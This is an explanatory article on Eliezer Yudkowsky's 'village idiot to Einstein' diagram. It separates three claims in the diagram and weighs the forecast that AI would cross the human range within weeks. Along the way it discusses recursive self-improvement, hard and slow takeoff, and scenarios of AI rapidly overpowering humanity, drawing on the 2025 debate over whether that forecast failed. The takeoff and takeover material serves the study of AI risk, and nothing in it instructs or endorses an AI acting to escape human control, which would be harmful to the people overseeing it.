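# From village idiot to Einstein: the claim that AI would cross the human range of intelligence almost at once

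## The scale and the three claims it carries

The village idiot to Einstein scale is a diagram of intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), published in a blog post on 23 May 2008. It is a horizontal line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein marked near the left end. The two humans are side by side, and the line continues to the right beyond human intelligence.

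Many readers inferred from the diagram that if all of humanity occupies so short a stretch, an AI that reached the level of a dull person would soon pass the cleverest person, with little warning. People have since had reason to return to the diagram, because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have spent years at uneven, roughly human levels. Whether this counts against Yudkowsky depends on what the diagram claimed, and readers have found at least three separate claims in it.

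### The drawings and Hofstadter's objection

The post, *My Childhood Role Model*, contains three versions of the line. Yudkowsky begins with the scale of everyday life, which has the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He calls this view parochial. People deal socially only with other people, so they only need to rank minds between those two points.

His own scale adds the mouse and the chimpanzee, pushes all four marks to the left and leaves the rest of the line open. His examples of what might go there come from science fiction: a "Jupiter Brain" (a computer the size of a planet) and the machine in Douglas Adams's novels that deduced the existence of rice pudding and income tax before anyone had connected its data banks.

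The remaining drawing is a caricature of other people's views. Yudkowsky credits Carl Shulman, a fellow researcher on the future of AI, with noticing that some academics who discuss transhumanism (the idea that technology could carry people past present human limits) seem to have a peculiar scale in mind. It runs at even intervals from the mouse through the chimpanzee, the village idiot, the average human, the college professor and the "transhuman" to Einstein. The joke is presumably that Einstein ranks above the transhuman.

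At the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of smarter-than-human AI, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the spacing of Yudkowsky's diagram, saying that Einstein ought to be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky, who had admired Hofstadter since childhood, writes that he was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had read about Jupiter Brains at the age of twelve, and he supposed that Hofstadter had no such picture of what belonged on the right-hand side.

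That may be unfair to Hofstadter. The post gives his remark without his reasons, and he could have meant either that little lies above Einstein or that the gap between a dull person and a great physicist is large compared with the gap between a dull person and a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky's discussion of planet-sized brains addresses only the first reading. Someone could accept that such brains are possible and still think the village idiot belongs much closer to the chimpanzee than Yudkowsky puts him.

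No measurement settles the matter, because the line has no units. IQ can't supply them because it ranks people against other people and gives no score to a mouse or a planet. Yudkowsky says he means distance "in the space of brain designs". A few lines later, he remarks that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot, which is a different measure, based on how minds look from outside.

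The post contains no timetable either. Its one figure in calendar time concerns how fast a finished mind might think. Yudkowsky calculates that a mind that needed five minutes for an important insight and slept eight hours a day would have time for 5,760 insights a month. He does not discuss how long engineers would need to build such a mind, or to get from a village idiot to an Einstein. Still, he writes that he drew the scale in lectures on the "intelligence explosion", a hypothesis about very rapid progress in AI, so readers had some excuse for connecting the picture with speed.

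### Three claims

Claim A is that intelligence could go far beyond Einstein's. Yudkowsky argues for it from the brain's history. Human ancestors needed to hunt deer and then argue over the meat, he says, and nothing in that life selected for skill at physics. He adds that a brain with trillions of synapses still struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. The arithmetic example is sound, since a pocket calculator beats everyone, but it shows only that machines can surpass humans at one narrow task. How far they could surpass humans in science or strategy remains a guess.

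Claim B is that human brains are close together in design. Yudkowsky (2006) gives the full argument, which comes from evolutionary biology, in a draft for an academic volume on global catastrophic risks. If an adaptation needs ten genes to work, and half the population carries each gene independently of the others, only 1 in 1,024 individuals will have all ten. An adaptation that works in so few individuals hardly helps the species, and natural selection cannot build further parts on top of it. Complex machinery with many interdependent parts must therefore be nearly universal in any species that reproduces sexually, as wings are among robins, though individuals can still differ in smaller ways, such as how smooth their feathers are.

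This argument holds that people's minds differ in tuning. The g factor, which statisticians derive from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, measures what Yudkowsky calls "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". The range from village idiot to Einstein is then a small dot on the range from amoeba to human.

The genetics is stronger evidence than Yudkowsky's point in the 2008 post that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, since mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Even if one accepts the genetics, it supports a conclusion only about the machinery, and leaves open how much better a well-tuned copy performs than a badly tuned one.

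Claim C is that AI will therefore cross the human range quickly. The human range is the span of ability from a low-performing human to the best one, on a single task or in general. The crossing time is the calendar time from the first AI at the bottom of that range to the first AI above its top. The post gives no crossing time, though Yudkowsky elsewhere spoke of weeks or hours.

Claim A is easy to mistake for claim C. Near the end of the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky writes that there is "no privileged reason" for AIs to climb slowly up the scale and then halt forever on the human dot. He denies that progress stops for good at the human level. An AI that took fifty years to get from the village idiot to Einstein, and then kept going, would be consistent with that sentence.

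### From design to time

Design distance is how much two minds differ in architecture, regardless of how much they differ in performance. The argument from claim B to claim C has two steps. First, the design distance between the village idiot and Einstein is small, so getting from one to the other should take little development effort, meaning the research, computing power and data that builders must use. Second, because the effort is small, the crossing time should be short.

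According to *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, there will be time to see powerful AI coming if AI has to crawl from village idiot to Einstein, but computers are more likely to "swoosh right past" the human level if all humans are nearly identical in hardware.

Written as a formula, with a constant rate of progress, the relation is simple:

crossing time = development effort ÷ rate of progress

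Design distance does not appear in the equation. To get from claim B to a small number on the left-hand side, one must also assume that effort increases with design distance and that the rate of progress is high enough to complete that effort quickly.

Broken machines give a reason to doubt the premise about effort. The same essay describes a hundred identical widget-making machines, each with one randomly chosen part broken. Some stop, some slow down, and some carry on because the part was unimportant. The machines are still nearly identical in design, but their output ranges from nothing to full speed. The essay takes the underlying point from the researcher Katja Grace: breaking a random piece often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random piece would make it better. Similarly, a brain-dead human has almost the same cognitive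 architecture as a living one, but nobody infers that an AI at the dead human's level would be a short step from an AI at the living human's level.

Another difficulty comes from Yudkowsky's own draft, in which he insists that the space of possible minds is enormous, that humans occupy a tiny part of it, and that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. If so, the closeness of two human brains is a fact about that tiny part. An AI that performs like a dull person need not have a brain like that person's, and the change that would make it perform like Einstein need not resemble whatever small adjustment separates that person from Einstein. The inference could still hold if AI designs also bunch together across the human range. That may well be true of a given family of systems, but it is an additional assumption about AI that human genetics cannot support.

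An invented example shows how claim B can hold while claim C fails. Suppose a laboratory does 100 units of research a year. Its chimpanzee-level and village-idiot-level systems have quite different architectures, and moving from the first to the second took 200 units, or two years. Its Einstein-level system shares 99% of its design with the village-idiot-level system. The other 1% is a few dozen settings that help only in the right combination, and finding that combination took 600 units. The crossing time was therefore six years, three times as long as the step up from the chimpanzee level, although the designs differed far less. In this example even the machines are close in design, which is more than claim B asserts.

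The inference can also fail because of the rate of progress. Suppose the search takes only 50 units, but every trial needs a long run on scarce hardware, so the laboratory completes 10 units a year. The crossing then takes five years. If the search takes 600 units, as before, but the laboratory completes 7,200 a year, the crossing takes a month. Yudkowsky's drawing would look the same in each of these cases.

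Whether the human range is "small" also depends on what it is compared with. If AI took sixty years to reach the village idiot and three more to reach Einstein, crossing the human range would take a twentieth as long as reaching it, and would look small on a timeline of the whole effort. Three years would still be plenty of time for people to live alongside machines of middling ability, argue about them and pass laws.

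### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, and a slow one years or more. Writers also call these "hard" and "soft" takeoffs, which a LessWrong reference article, *intelligence explosion*, distinguishes by speed alone. The time AI takes to cross the human range covers only the beginning of a takeoff. An AI could pass Einstein within a month of reaching the village idiot's level and then improve slowly, or it could spend a decade inside the human range and then improve quickly.

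The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a popular introduction from the same circle, illustrates slow takeoff with an invented extension of IQ and warns in capitals that IQ does not work this way. It puts rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the village idiot at 60, average humans at 100 and Einstein at 200. This spacing is very different from that in Yudkowsky's drawing. The climb from chimpanzee to village idiot covers 30 points and the human range covers 140, so a computer that gained ten points a year would need three years for the climb and fourteen for the range. People who share most of Yudkowsky's concerns have evidently pictured the scale with Einstein far off to the right, much as Hofstadter wanted.

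The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI systems, which then improve AI further. The statistician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky compares it to a pen balanced on its tip, which falls faster the further it tilts, because smarter systems would find it easier to make themselves smarter still. In the formula, recursion makes the rate of progress rise as the AI improves. If the invented laboratory's rate doubled every year, from 100 units to 200 to 400, it would finish its 600 units in two years and nine months instead of six years.

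How strongly the rate rises depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement each improvement produces. The spacing of human brains does not show how large those returns are. In a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky himself identifies them as the key issue.

Claim C also depends on how long each round of self-improvement takes. If each round needs a six-month training run, and the AI needs four rounds to cross the human range, the crossing takes two years even though the AI improves itself in every round. Toby Ord's paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses the feedback loop mathematically and finds that "singular" growth, in which ability would shoot towards infinity at a finite date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. It requires the generation time, the time to go once around the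 loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming singular.

### Where claim C was stated

Claim C has more than one source, and the versions differ on what would carry AI across the human range. Yudkowsky's version appears in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the published form of the 2006 draft. He writes there that AI may make an "apparently sharp jump" in intelligence. He asks the reader to imagine AI moving up the scale at a steady pace, past the mouse and the chimpanzee, while people keep calling it dumb because everything below a dumb human looks dumb to them. It then crosses the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein in a month or so, and observers mistake steady progress over a short distance for a leap.

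This version of claim C requires only a constant rate and a small enough gap, with no recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky offered it as an illustration and doubted that events would follow it exactly, mainly because he expected self-improvement to come in jumps rather than at a slow, steady pace. He compared the threshold to criticality in nuclear fission. In lines quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he calls sharp jumps "possible, likely" and "the dominant probability", but says that this is his current opinion and that he has no precise theory from which to calculate it.

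The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the volume in which that chapter appeared, reused the comparison between the village idiot and Einstein in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He also gave claim C its best-known image, a train passing through a station. People tend to shorten the line. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, for example, describes the train as simply not stopping at "Humanville Station". Bostrom's wording is more guarded. He wrote that the train "might not pause or even decelerate" there and is "likely to swoosh right by". Not slowing down describes the train's rate of progress, but the time it takes to clear the station also depends on the length of the platform. The word "swoosh" implies that this time is short.

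Claim C reached general readers through Tim Urban's blog *Wait But Why*. *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) describes an AI at the level of a village idiot with the goal of improving its own intelligence. It does so and is perhaps now at Einstein's level, which makes the next improvement easier and larger, and so on upwards. *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015) reproduced this passage within a fortnight. Urban's version depends on recursion from the first step, and that step is the weak one. Few humans can do useful research on AI, and a village idiot cannot. If the research needs skills from near the top of the human range, an AI can start improving itself only after it has crossed most of that range by other means. Recursive self-improvement would then explain a rapid departure from the human range but not a rapid passage through it. An AI that was good at AI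 research but poor at much else might escape this objection, but it would then be unclear what placing it at a single point on the line meant.

Others have based claim C on hardware. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that it may take a long time to develop an AI that can do a given task at all, but that once AIs reach the human level at that task, they tend to outdo every human "almost immediately". The paper's reason is that computers have speed, memory and focus that brains cannot match, with microprocessors running around a million to a billion times faster than neurons. Its example is the board game Go, at which programs struggled to compete with people but quickly surpassed them after catching up. The argument assumes that when an AI draws level with people, more speed and memory can fix its remaining weaknesses. It doesn't depend on human brains being similar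 to one another or on AI improving itself.

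## The case that a forecast was made and failed

Critics of the village idiot to Einstein scale say that claim C, that AI would cross the human range quickly, was a forecast and that language models have refuted it. The diagram has no timetable, so they rely on what Yudkowsky and people around him said about speed elsewhere, and on his answer when the subject came up in 2025.

### Weeks or hours

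Yudkowsky gave his plainest definition of "fast" in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, the year of the diagram. He expected that AI would at some point "go FOOM", his phrase for a fast, local increase in capability. He defined "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He expected the result to be an AI far smarter than anything else around, which could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. He thought this would probably include full-scale molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials molecule by molecule.

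This definition doesn't specify where on the scale the jump begins, so a ten-year crossing of the human range followed by a one-week jump to nanotechnology would satisfy it. The link to the human range comes from his book chapter of the same year, in which AI crosses that range in about a month. Critics can accept that he meant the month only as an illustration. If the crossing turns out to take several years, the illustration was still wrong by a factor of thirty or more, and people who based their expectations on it were badly misled.

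Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger whose essays brought these arguments to a wide audience, gave a more vivid version while discussing whether OpenAI should make its AI open to everyone. He described a "hard takeoff" as one in which a little more research suddenly produces an enormous gain in intelligence, meaning the ability to get things done. In his example, a laboratory has a toy AI as smart as a cow on January 1. By February 1 the AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and has started building a ring around the sun.

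Alexander's example makes a better test than the definition of FOOM because it specifies both a starting and a finishing level. A cow is well below the village idiot, and no mathematician has managed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the AI has to cross the whole human range within that January, with time left over for the ring. Alexander's AI crosses the range because its ability leaps, while the AI in Yudkowsky's illustration moves at a constant rate over a short distance. Alexander was also reporting what Bostrom and others feared might happen, so it would be unfair to count the example as his own prediction, but it is good evidence of how fast a well-informed writer understood a hard takeoff to be.

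At least one insider understood the claim in the same way. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, someone who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, recalled taking him to mean at the time that AI would go within days, weeks or months from almost totally incapable of intellectual work to able to overpower humanity.

This recollection deserves some caution because the commenter wrote it years later and now thinks the claim was mistaken. The commenter also argued that many predictions people around MIRI made in those years only make sense if one believes in a very short span, an argument that depends less on memory. But the commenter wished that everyone had been clearer about what they were predicting. This lack of clarity weakens the case a little, because a forecast that even colleagues had to reconstruct was not very precise.

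Another participant thought that newcomers to the debate tended to miss how fast a takeoff the earlier writers meant. Someone who hears "fast takeoff" in the 2020s may picture three or four years, which would be fast for most technologies but is slow by Yudkowsky's definition in the Hanson debate.

### A deadline derived in 2023

In 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, a LessWrong reader worked out what the diagram implied about when AI would reach Einstein's level. The reader reasoned that if the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot, AI should cross it much faster. The reader put GPT-2, released in 2019, at roughly the level of a chimpanzee, and GPT-4 somewhere above the village idiot. On this reasoning, AI had crossed the lower gap in about four years and should reach Einstein's level within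 about another year.

The reader thought this very unlikely and doubted that Yudkowsky still believed it. If he didn't, he had changed his mind about something important, and the reader had not seen him acknowledge it.

The argument relies on a simple relation, which holds if progress is steady:

crossing time = time taken over the lower gap ÷ (lower gap ÷ upper gap)

In an aside, the reader imagined AI covering twenty steps the size of the upper gap in four years, or about two and a half months per step. A one-year deadline was therefore generous to Yudkowsky, since it required the lower gap to be only four times the upper one.

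The year ended in the spring of 2024, when the best models still struggled with long chains of reasoning. The same relation can also be used to estimate the gaps from the time taken to cross them. By August 2025, twenty-nine months after the release of GPT-4, nobody in these discussions claimed that AI had reached Einstein's level. If the lower gap took forty-eight months and the upper one had already taken more than twenty-nine, the lower gap is less than 1.7 times as large as the upper one. A diagram drawn to those proportions would put Einstein far to the right of the village idiot, which would lend some support to Hofstadter's complaint about the spacing.

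All of this depends on how AI models are matched to levels of intelligence. Nobody tested GPT-2 against chimpanzees. Other users replied that GPT-4 was still far below the village idiot at most of the things a village idiot uses his brain for. The reader answered that if GPT-4 and village idiots swapped abilities, people would immediately say that AI had not yet reached the level of the village idiot.

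I think this is a fair check for double standards, but people mostly judge GPT-4 by its writing, which is what it does best.

Another commenter in the same discussion recalled expecting a quick crossing. Before GPT, machines had seemed either dramatically better than people or dramatically worse. A calculator multiplies vastly faster than any human but can't write a poem. If someone had announced a plan to build a GPT, the commenter would have expected it not to work at all or, less probably, to be superintelligent. The commenter had not considered that it might work fairly well but keep making silly mistakes.

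Yudkowsky had made a similar observation in an interview after GPT-4's release, saying that the model was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had been visualizing. He explained that it was much easier to picture an AI with all the capabilities than one with only some of them. He had therefore not dwelt enough on the intermediate stage, which he thought was to some extent a predictable sort of mistake. He was talking about what he had pictured, and did not revise the diagram or give a new estimate of the crossing time.

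### The exchange of 2025

The fullest admission came in late summer 2025. The X user julianboolean_ wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart with the tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein was "completely wrong".

Yudkowsky replied that he had "underestimated this distance", at least partly out of "youthful idealism". He also defended himself, saying that he had won a bet against his peers on the question and that the delay was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two models OpenAI released in 2024.

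Buck Shlegeris then brought the exchange to LessWrong. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced him as chief technology officer of Redwood Research, an independent organisation that works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), and mentioned his earlier work on research and outreach at MIRI. He wrote that he had long considered the village idiot and Einstein claim the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his circle being "super wrong" about how AI would go. He added that, as far as he knew, they had "totally failed to publicly reckon with it", even though the error had become increasingly obvious over the previous eight years.

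He welcomed Yudkowsky's reply but also wanted to know why Yudkowsky had got this wrong, how the correction affected his opinion of the rest of the problem, and how much time he now expected between different levels of intelligence.

The charge that nobody had reckoned with the error is a little too strong, given the remarks about GPT-4 in the interview. But those remarks were brief and addressed nothing Shlegeris was asking about.

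Adam Scholl, another participant, objected that he had always taken the diagram to be about how much room there is above human intelligence, and he asked what recent evidence could bear on that. Shlegeris replied that Scholl was right and that he had been sloppy in reading Yudkowsky as conceding a mistake about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the next. He now agreed with the 2008 post, though he wished it had been clearer. He added that Yudkowsky might have misread himself in the same way, because Yudkowsky's later posts on X fitted the interpretation that Shlegeris was withdrawing.

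Yudkowsky then joined the thread and told Shlegeris that he didn't need to take anything back, because he had interpreted him accurately the first time. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and that he had not thought either of them was discussing how vast the space above that range is.

That reply is the critics' best evidence. Scholl had just offered a reading on which Yudkowsky had made no mistake, and Shlegeris, Yudkowsky's sharpest critic in the thread, had accepted it. Yudkowsky still confirmed that he had held a view about calendar time and that the view was wrong. His admission makes it hard to argue that claim C came only from careless readers of the picture, whatever the 2008 post itself contains.

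### How much he conceded

The concession applies to claim C but doesn't affect claim A. Yudkowsky explicitly set aside the question of how far intelligence could go beyond Einstein's, and a slow passage through the human range gives us little evidence about that.

Claim B, about the similarity of human brains, also still stands, since the genetics behind it never depended on AI. But the inference from B to C is weaker. Yudkowsky admitted that the crossing took longer than he had expected, which could be because it required more effort than the small design distance suggested, or because progress was slower than he assumed. The word "distance" in his first reply suggests the problem was effort, but his second reply was about time, which fits either explanation.

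He also used the word "apparently" for both ends of the range. A system can appear to be a village idiot in conversation while working quite differently inside, and another commenter promptly asked what made "village idiot" a sensible description of current programs. This hardly matters for the forecast about the crossing, because the illustration in his 2008 chapter was about what onlookers would see, and they have seen something different.

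His dating of the village idiot's level to 2024 helps his case more. If o1 was the first model to reach it, the lower gap took about five and a half years from GPT-2, and the upper gap had lasted about a year by the time of the exchange. The lower gap could still be more than five times as large as the upper one, and the diagram's proportions might turn out to be roughly right. So the 2023 test depends on a judgement on which reasonable people differ by more than a year. That judgement does not affect the figure of about a month, because far more than a month had passed on either dating.

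### What follows from the error

Shlegeris wanted to know how the correction changed Yudkowsky's view of the rest of the problem, because much of the worry about AI depended on speed. Alexander had explained this connection alongside his story about the cow. He wrote that if AI "saunters lazily" from below human level to human level and beyond, there will probably be many AIs of about equal ability, which people can adjust until they cooperate. The main worry is then who controls them. If AI covers the same range in a month, people won't have time to make those adjustments.

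Suppose, for illustration, that safety researchers need six months to find a dangerous tendency in a model, work out a remedy and check that it holds in the next model. If AI crossed the human range in one month, they could not complete a single round of this work, but if the crossing took three years, they could complete six, on systems capable enough to show some of the behaviour that people worry about. A plan that depends on learning from mistakes would be at least worth attempting over those three years, though hopeless if the crossing took a month.

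The error also bears on how much to trust the rest of the fast-takeoff view. The main rival view came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who debated takeoff speeds with Yudkowsky in 2021. Christiano expected very powerful AI to arrive some years before incredibly powerful AI, and to change the world a good deal in the meantime. One participant in the 2025 thread reread part of that debate and thought Christiano looked "mildly better" because he had predicted more revenue and investment before general AI, and smoother progress in programming. The participant also found the debate hard to grade because Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions.

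Another LessWrong commenter made a similar argument about investment. The slower view predicted massive investment in AI before the most powerful systems arrived. The faster view predicted almost nothing about investment, though Yudkowsky had expected no large economic effects before those systems arrived. Massive investment then came. The commenter counted this as evidence against a fast takeoff but did not consider the view "already falsified". As a made-up example, if the probability of such investment was 80% under the slower view and 40% under the faster one, someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should raise the probability of the slower one from 50% to about 67%.

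A further criticism concerns confidence in a fast takeoff, and it would stand even if AI had crossed the human range in two weeks. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky's judgement about AI, argues that nobody in the early or mid-2000s could reasonably have been very confident that takeoff would be fast. The arguments for it had significant gaps, and their proponents had not yet dealt with many possible counterarguments. When other writers later published some of these, a number of people became much more sympathetic to a slow takeoff. The essay does not claim a consensus against fast takeoff. Yudkowsky's own record on confidence is mixed, since he thought a sharp jump was the most likely outcome but admitted that he had no precise theory behind that opinion.

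Extra time is not enough to ensure safety. Researchers can study a human-level model for years and still be surprised by its successor if the dangerous behaviour appears only at higher levels of ability. But people who planned on having only a month ruled out much useful work that the actual pace allowed.

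## The case that the chart was misread or that the delay is short

Yudkowsky's admission puzzled some people who had sided with him. One of them, Adam Scholl, also doubted that the takeoff people had argued about had begun.

### Room above Einstein

Scholl read the diagram as a warning that the gaps people know, between one human and another or between humans and other animals, are a poor guide to how large such gaps could be in principle. Another participant had always understood it the same way, and wrote that nothing in the picture bears on how long AI will take to equal Einstein.

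The text of *My Childhood Role Model* supports the view that the chart was misread, since it ends with advice about ambition. Yudkowsky tells readers not to take only human beings as their ideals, because people who attempt only what seems humanly possible will ask too little of themselves. Einstein, he points out, did not wonder whether he was allowed to do better than Newton. The space to the right of Einstein on the line gives readers something higher to look up to, whatever they think about how fast engineers will work. Yudkowsky also grants that his examples come from novels and that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy.

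In the comments under the post, Anna Salamon pointed out that the line could show how much design effort it takes to build a mind, or how much that mind can accomplish. She thought the gap between chimpanzee and human was obviously far larger than the gaps among humans if the line showed design effort, because the genetic differences took far longer to evolve, but that this was less clear if it showed accomplishments. Yudkowsky called this a fair point, though he doubted that drawing the line these two ways would make as much difference as his commenters supposed. He wanted to depict "the generator that spins to produce accomplishments". If one of two identical Einsteins spent his life in an asylum, he would achieve less without being any less intelligent.

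So Yudkowsky accepted in 2008 that the diagram made sense as a picture of effort, and effort connects the diagram to time. A reader who concluded that the last stretch would take AI developers little effort was going only slightly beyond the post.

Other writers claimed that there is room above human intelligence without giving a timetable. *Plenty of Room Above Us* describes human ability as an accidental marker rather than a natural plateau, set by evolutionary constraints such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* separates the question of how far AIs could exceed humans from the question of how easily anyone could get them there. Scott Alexander combined the two in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), which introduces the diagram as Yudkowsky's correction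 to forecasters' expectations of AI progress. This turns a picture of possible minds into a picture of how AI progresses over time. Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter had already done the same by describing an AI that crosses the human range in a month.

The reading therefore works better as a defence of the post than of Yudkowsky, who confirmed that he had also held a view about time. Evidence could still count against the diagram. If AI systems equalled the best humans in many fields and then stayed there for decades while developers kept adding computing power, people would have good reason to suspect a limit not far above Einstein. On this reading, the years AI systems take to reach that level are not evidence against the diagram.

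One participant argued that the diagram had aged well as a description of AI itself, because the stronger and weaker models of 2025 had roughly the same architecture and training, with various tweaks. The participant compared Meta's Llama 4 to the village idiot, OpenAI's GPT-5 to Einstein, and a very small model to the chimpanzee, and guessed that Robin Hanson would have been surprised in 2008 to learn how similar and unspecialized the models would be.

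If AI designs do bunch together in this way, the inference from human brains to machines is fairer. But the same observation undermines the inference that similar designs will arrive close together in time. GPT-5 came out twenty-nine months after GPT-4. If those two also differ mostly by tweaks, developers needed more than two years to find those tweaks.

The participant also predicted from the diagram that the chips, energy and code behind the best models of 2025 would be enough to train and run a superintelligence, given better methods of the kind that ordinary human researchers discover. As support, the participant noted that developers could by then train a model of GPT-4's level with far fewer resources than the original had needed. This claim about the room for improvement can be tested, but a fall in the resources needed for a level that developers have already reached is only weak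 evidence about higher levels.

### Seven per cent of seventy-five years

Yudkowsky's own defence accepted that the question was about time. He wrote that the delay was "less than 7% of the distance in AI's 75-year journey", without specifying which years he was counting. Seven per cent of 75 years is five years and three months, so he probably had about five years in mind:

5 ÷ 75 = 6.7%

The 75 years before 2025 begin in 1950, when Alan Turing published his paper on whether machines can think. Other starting dates are just as reasonable, and the percentage depends heavily on the choice.

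| Start of the count | Years to 2025 | Five years as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 1950, Turing's paper | 75 | 6.7% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name | 69 | 7.2% |
| 2012, the breakthrough of deep neural networks in image recognition | 13 | 38% |
| 2018, OpenAI's first GPT model | 7 | 71% |

The five-year figure also depends on when the crossing is taken to start and end. Counting from GPT-2 to the 2025 exchange gives about six and a half years, or 8.7% of 75. Counting from GPT-4o, one of the two models with which Yudkowsky said AI had arguably first reached the village idiot's level, gives about fifteen months, or 1.7%. All these figures use 2025 as the end of the crossing. If it took another five years, the first row of the table would become 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

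One commenter wrote that the curve would still be very nearly vertical even if getting from the village idiot to beyond Einstein took another ten years, a further "AI winter" (a period when funding and interest dry up) and two major theoretical breakthroughs. That is true on a chart of the whole history of life, but ten years would take up more than a tenth of the width of a chart of AI research since 1950, and a quarter of a chart of one person's career. Another participant said more generally that people who agree about a rate of growth can still disagree about whether it is sudden, because they have different spans of time in mind.

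Warning time does not depend on how many years the chart covers. If AI research had begun in 1650, five years would be 1.3% of its history and the crossing would look even more abrupt, but legislators and safety researchers would still have five years to work in.

The percentage is more useful as a check on the drawing's proportions. If AI took seventy years to reach the village idiot and then five to reach Einstein, the first stretch was fourteen times as long as the second, which looks a lot like Yudkowsky's line. However, this comparison treats a year of research in the 1950s as equal to a year in the 2020s, when far more people and computers were at work. Suppose, for illustration, that the effort going into AI grew by 10% every year for 75 years. The last five years would then contain 38% of the total. At 30% growth they would contain 73%, and the human range would take up most of a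 line drawn in units of effort.

In a LessWrong discussion in about 2021, a commenter imitated Yudkowsky's reasoning with a calculation about *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of modern humans that appeared about 2 million years ago. Life began about 3.77 billion years ago, so the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about 0.05% of the history of life. The same share of the 65 years that AI research had lasted by then is about twelve days, which would be the time between an AI that could establish a *Homo erectus* civilization and one that could establish a human civilization. The commenter added that in Yudkowsky's view it might just as well be an hour. Yudkowsky replied that this was a pretty good model of him, and that for a second he had tried to remember where he'd said it.

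The compliment to the imitation was made in passing and should not be read as a forecast, and the imitation set recursive self-improvement aside. But the imitation measures time as a fraction of history, as the 7% defence does. On Yudkowsky's diagram, the gap between the village idiot and Einstein should be smaller than the gap between *Homo erectus* and modern humans, yet five years out of 75 is more than a hundred times the share in the imitation. Measuring the delay as a fraction of history makes it sound short but does not make the prediction any better.

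Another commenter thought it too early to call the diagram a mistake. This person wrote that the best language models barely reasoned until December 2024, and that eight months later two systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. If AI reached Einstein's level within a couple of years of that, the commenter argued, the diagram would look very good. This is a fair point about the diagram's proportions if one counts from the end of 2024, but a couple of years is still about twenty-four times as long as the month in Yudkowsky's illustration.

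The Olympiad was probably also the subject of the bet Yudkowsky mentioned winning, since another participant in the thread recalled a wager about it and judged that he had won. He deserves credit for that. But the bet was about when AI would reach a high level at one kind of problem, and someone could win it while being quite wrong about how long AI would take to get there from a low level.

### Doublings of world output

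Scholl also argued that the old debates were mostly about what happens once AI is much more advanced than anything built so far. He used Paul Christiano's definition of when that period begins. Christiano expected a slow takeoff but, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gave a fast one a probability of about one third.

In a 2018 essay, Christiano defined slow takeoff in terms of world output, the value of everything the world's economy produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before any single year in which it doubles. He also expected output to double over eight years before it doubled over two. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace, doubling takes about twenty-three years.

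He chose output as an indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. He argued that AI good enough to bring perhaps 50% growth would come before any AI powerful enough to bring 100%, probably by years. His "slow" takeoff is still quick by some standards. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports that Bostrom used "slow" only for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and called one lasting months or years "moderate".

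Scholl wrote that, as of 2025, nobody had seen a doubling of this kind, or even a discernible effect of AI on world output. Takeoff in Christiano's sense had apparently not started, so there had been little chance to observe whether it would be slow. Another participant replied that takeoff had begun and that AI was already speeding up programming and mathematics. Scholl answered that Christiano had expected a transformed world before the most powerful AI, and the world was clearly not transformed yet. Anyone who thought takeoff was already under way, or due within a couple of years, was therefore describing what Christiano would call a fast takeoff. Scholl himself expected neither.

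Some arithmetic in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supports the first half of this argument and weakens the second. Suppose AIs can do the same work as people, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. In the year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output, the total doubles from two times human output to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1% of human output. Over those four years the total rose from about 1.01 times human output to 2, and ordinary growth in human output pushes that increase past a doubling. This takeoff therefore counts as slow on Christiano's definition, even though AI grew from about 1% of the economy to half of it in four years.

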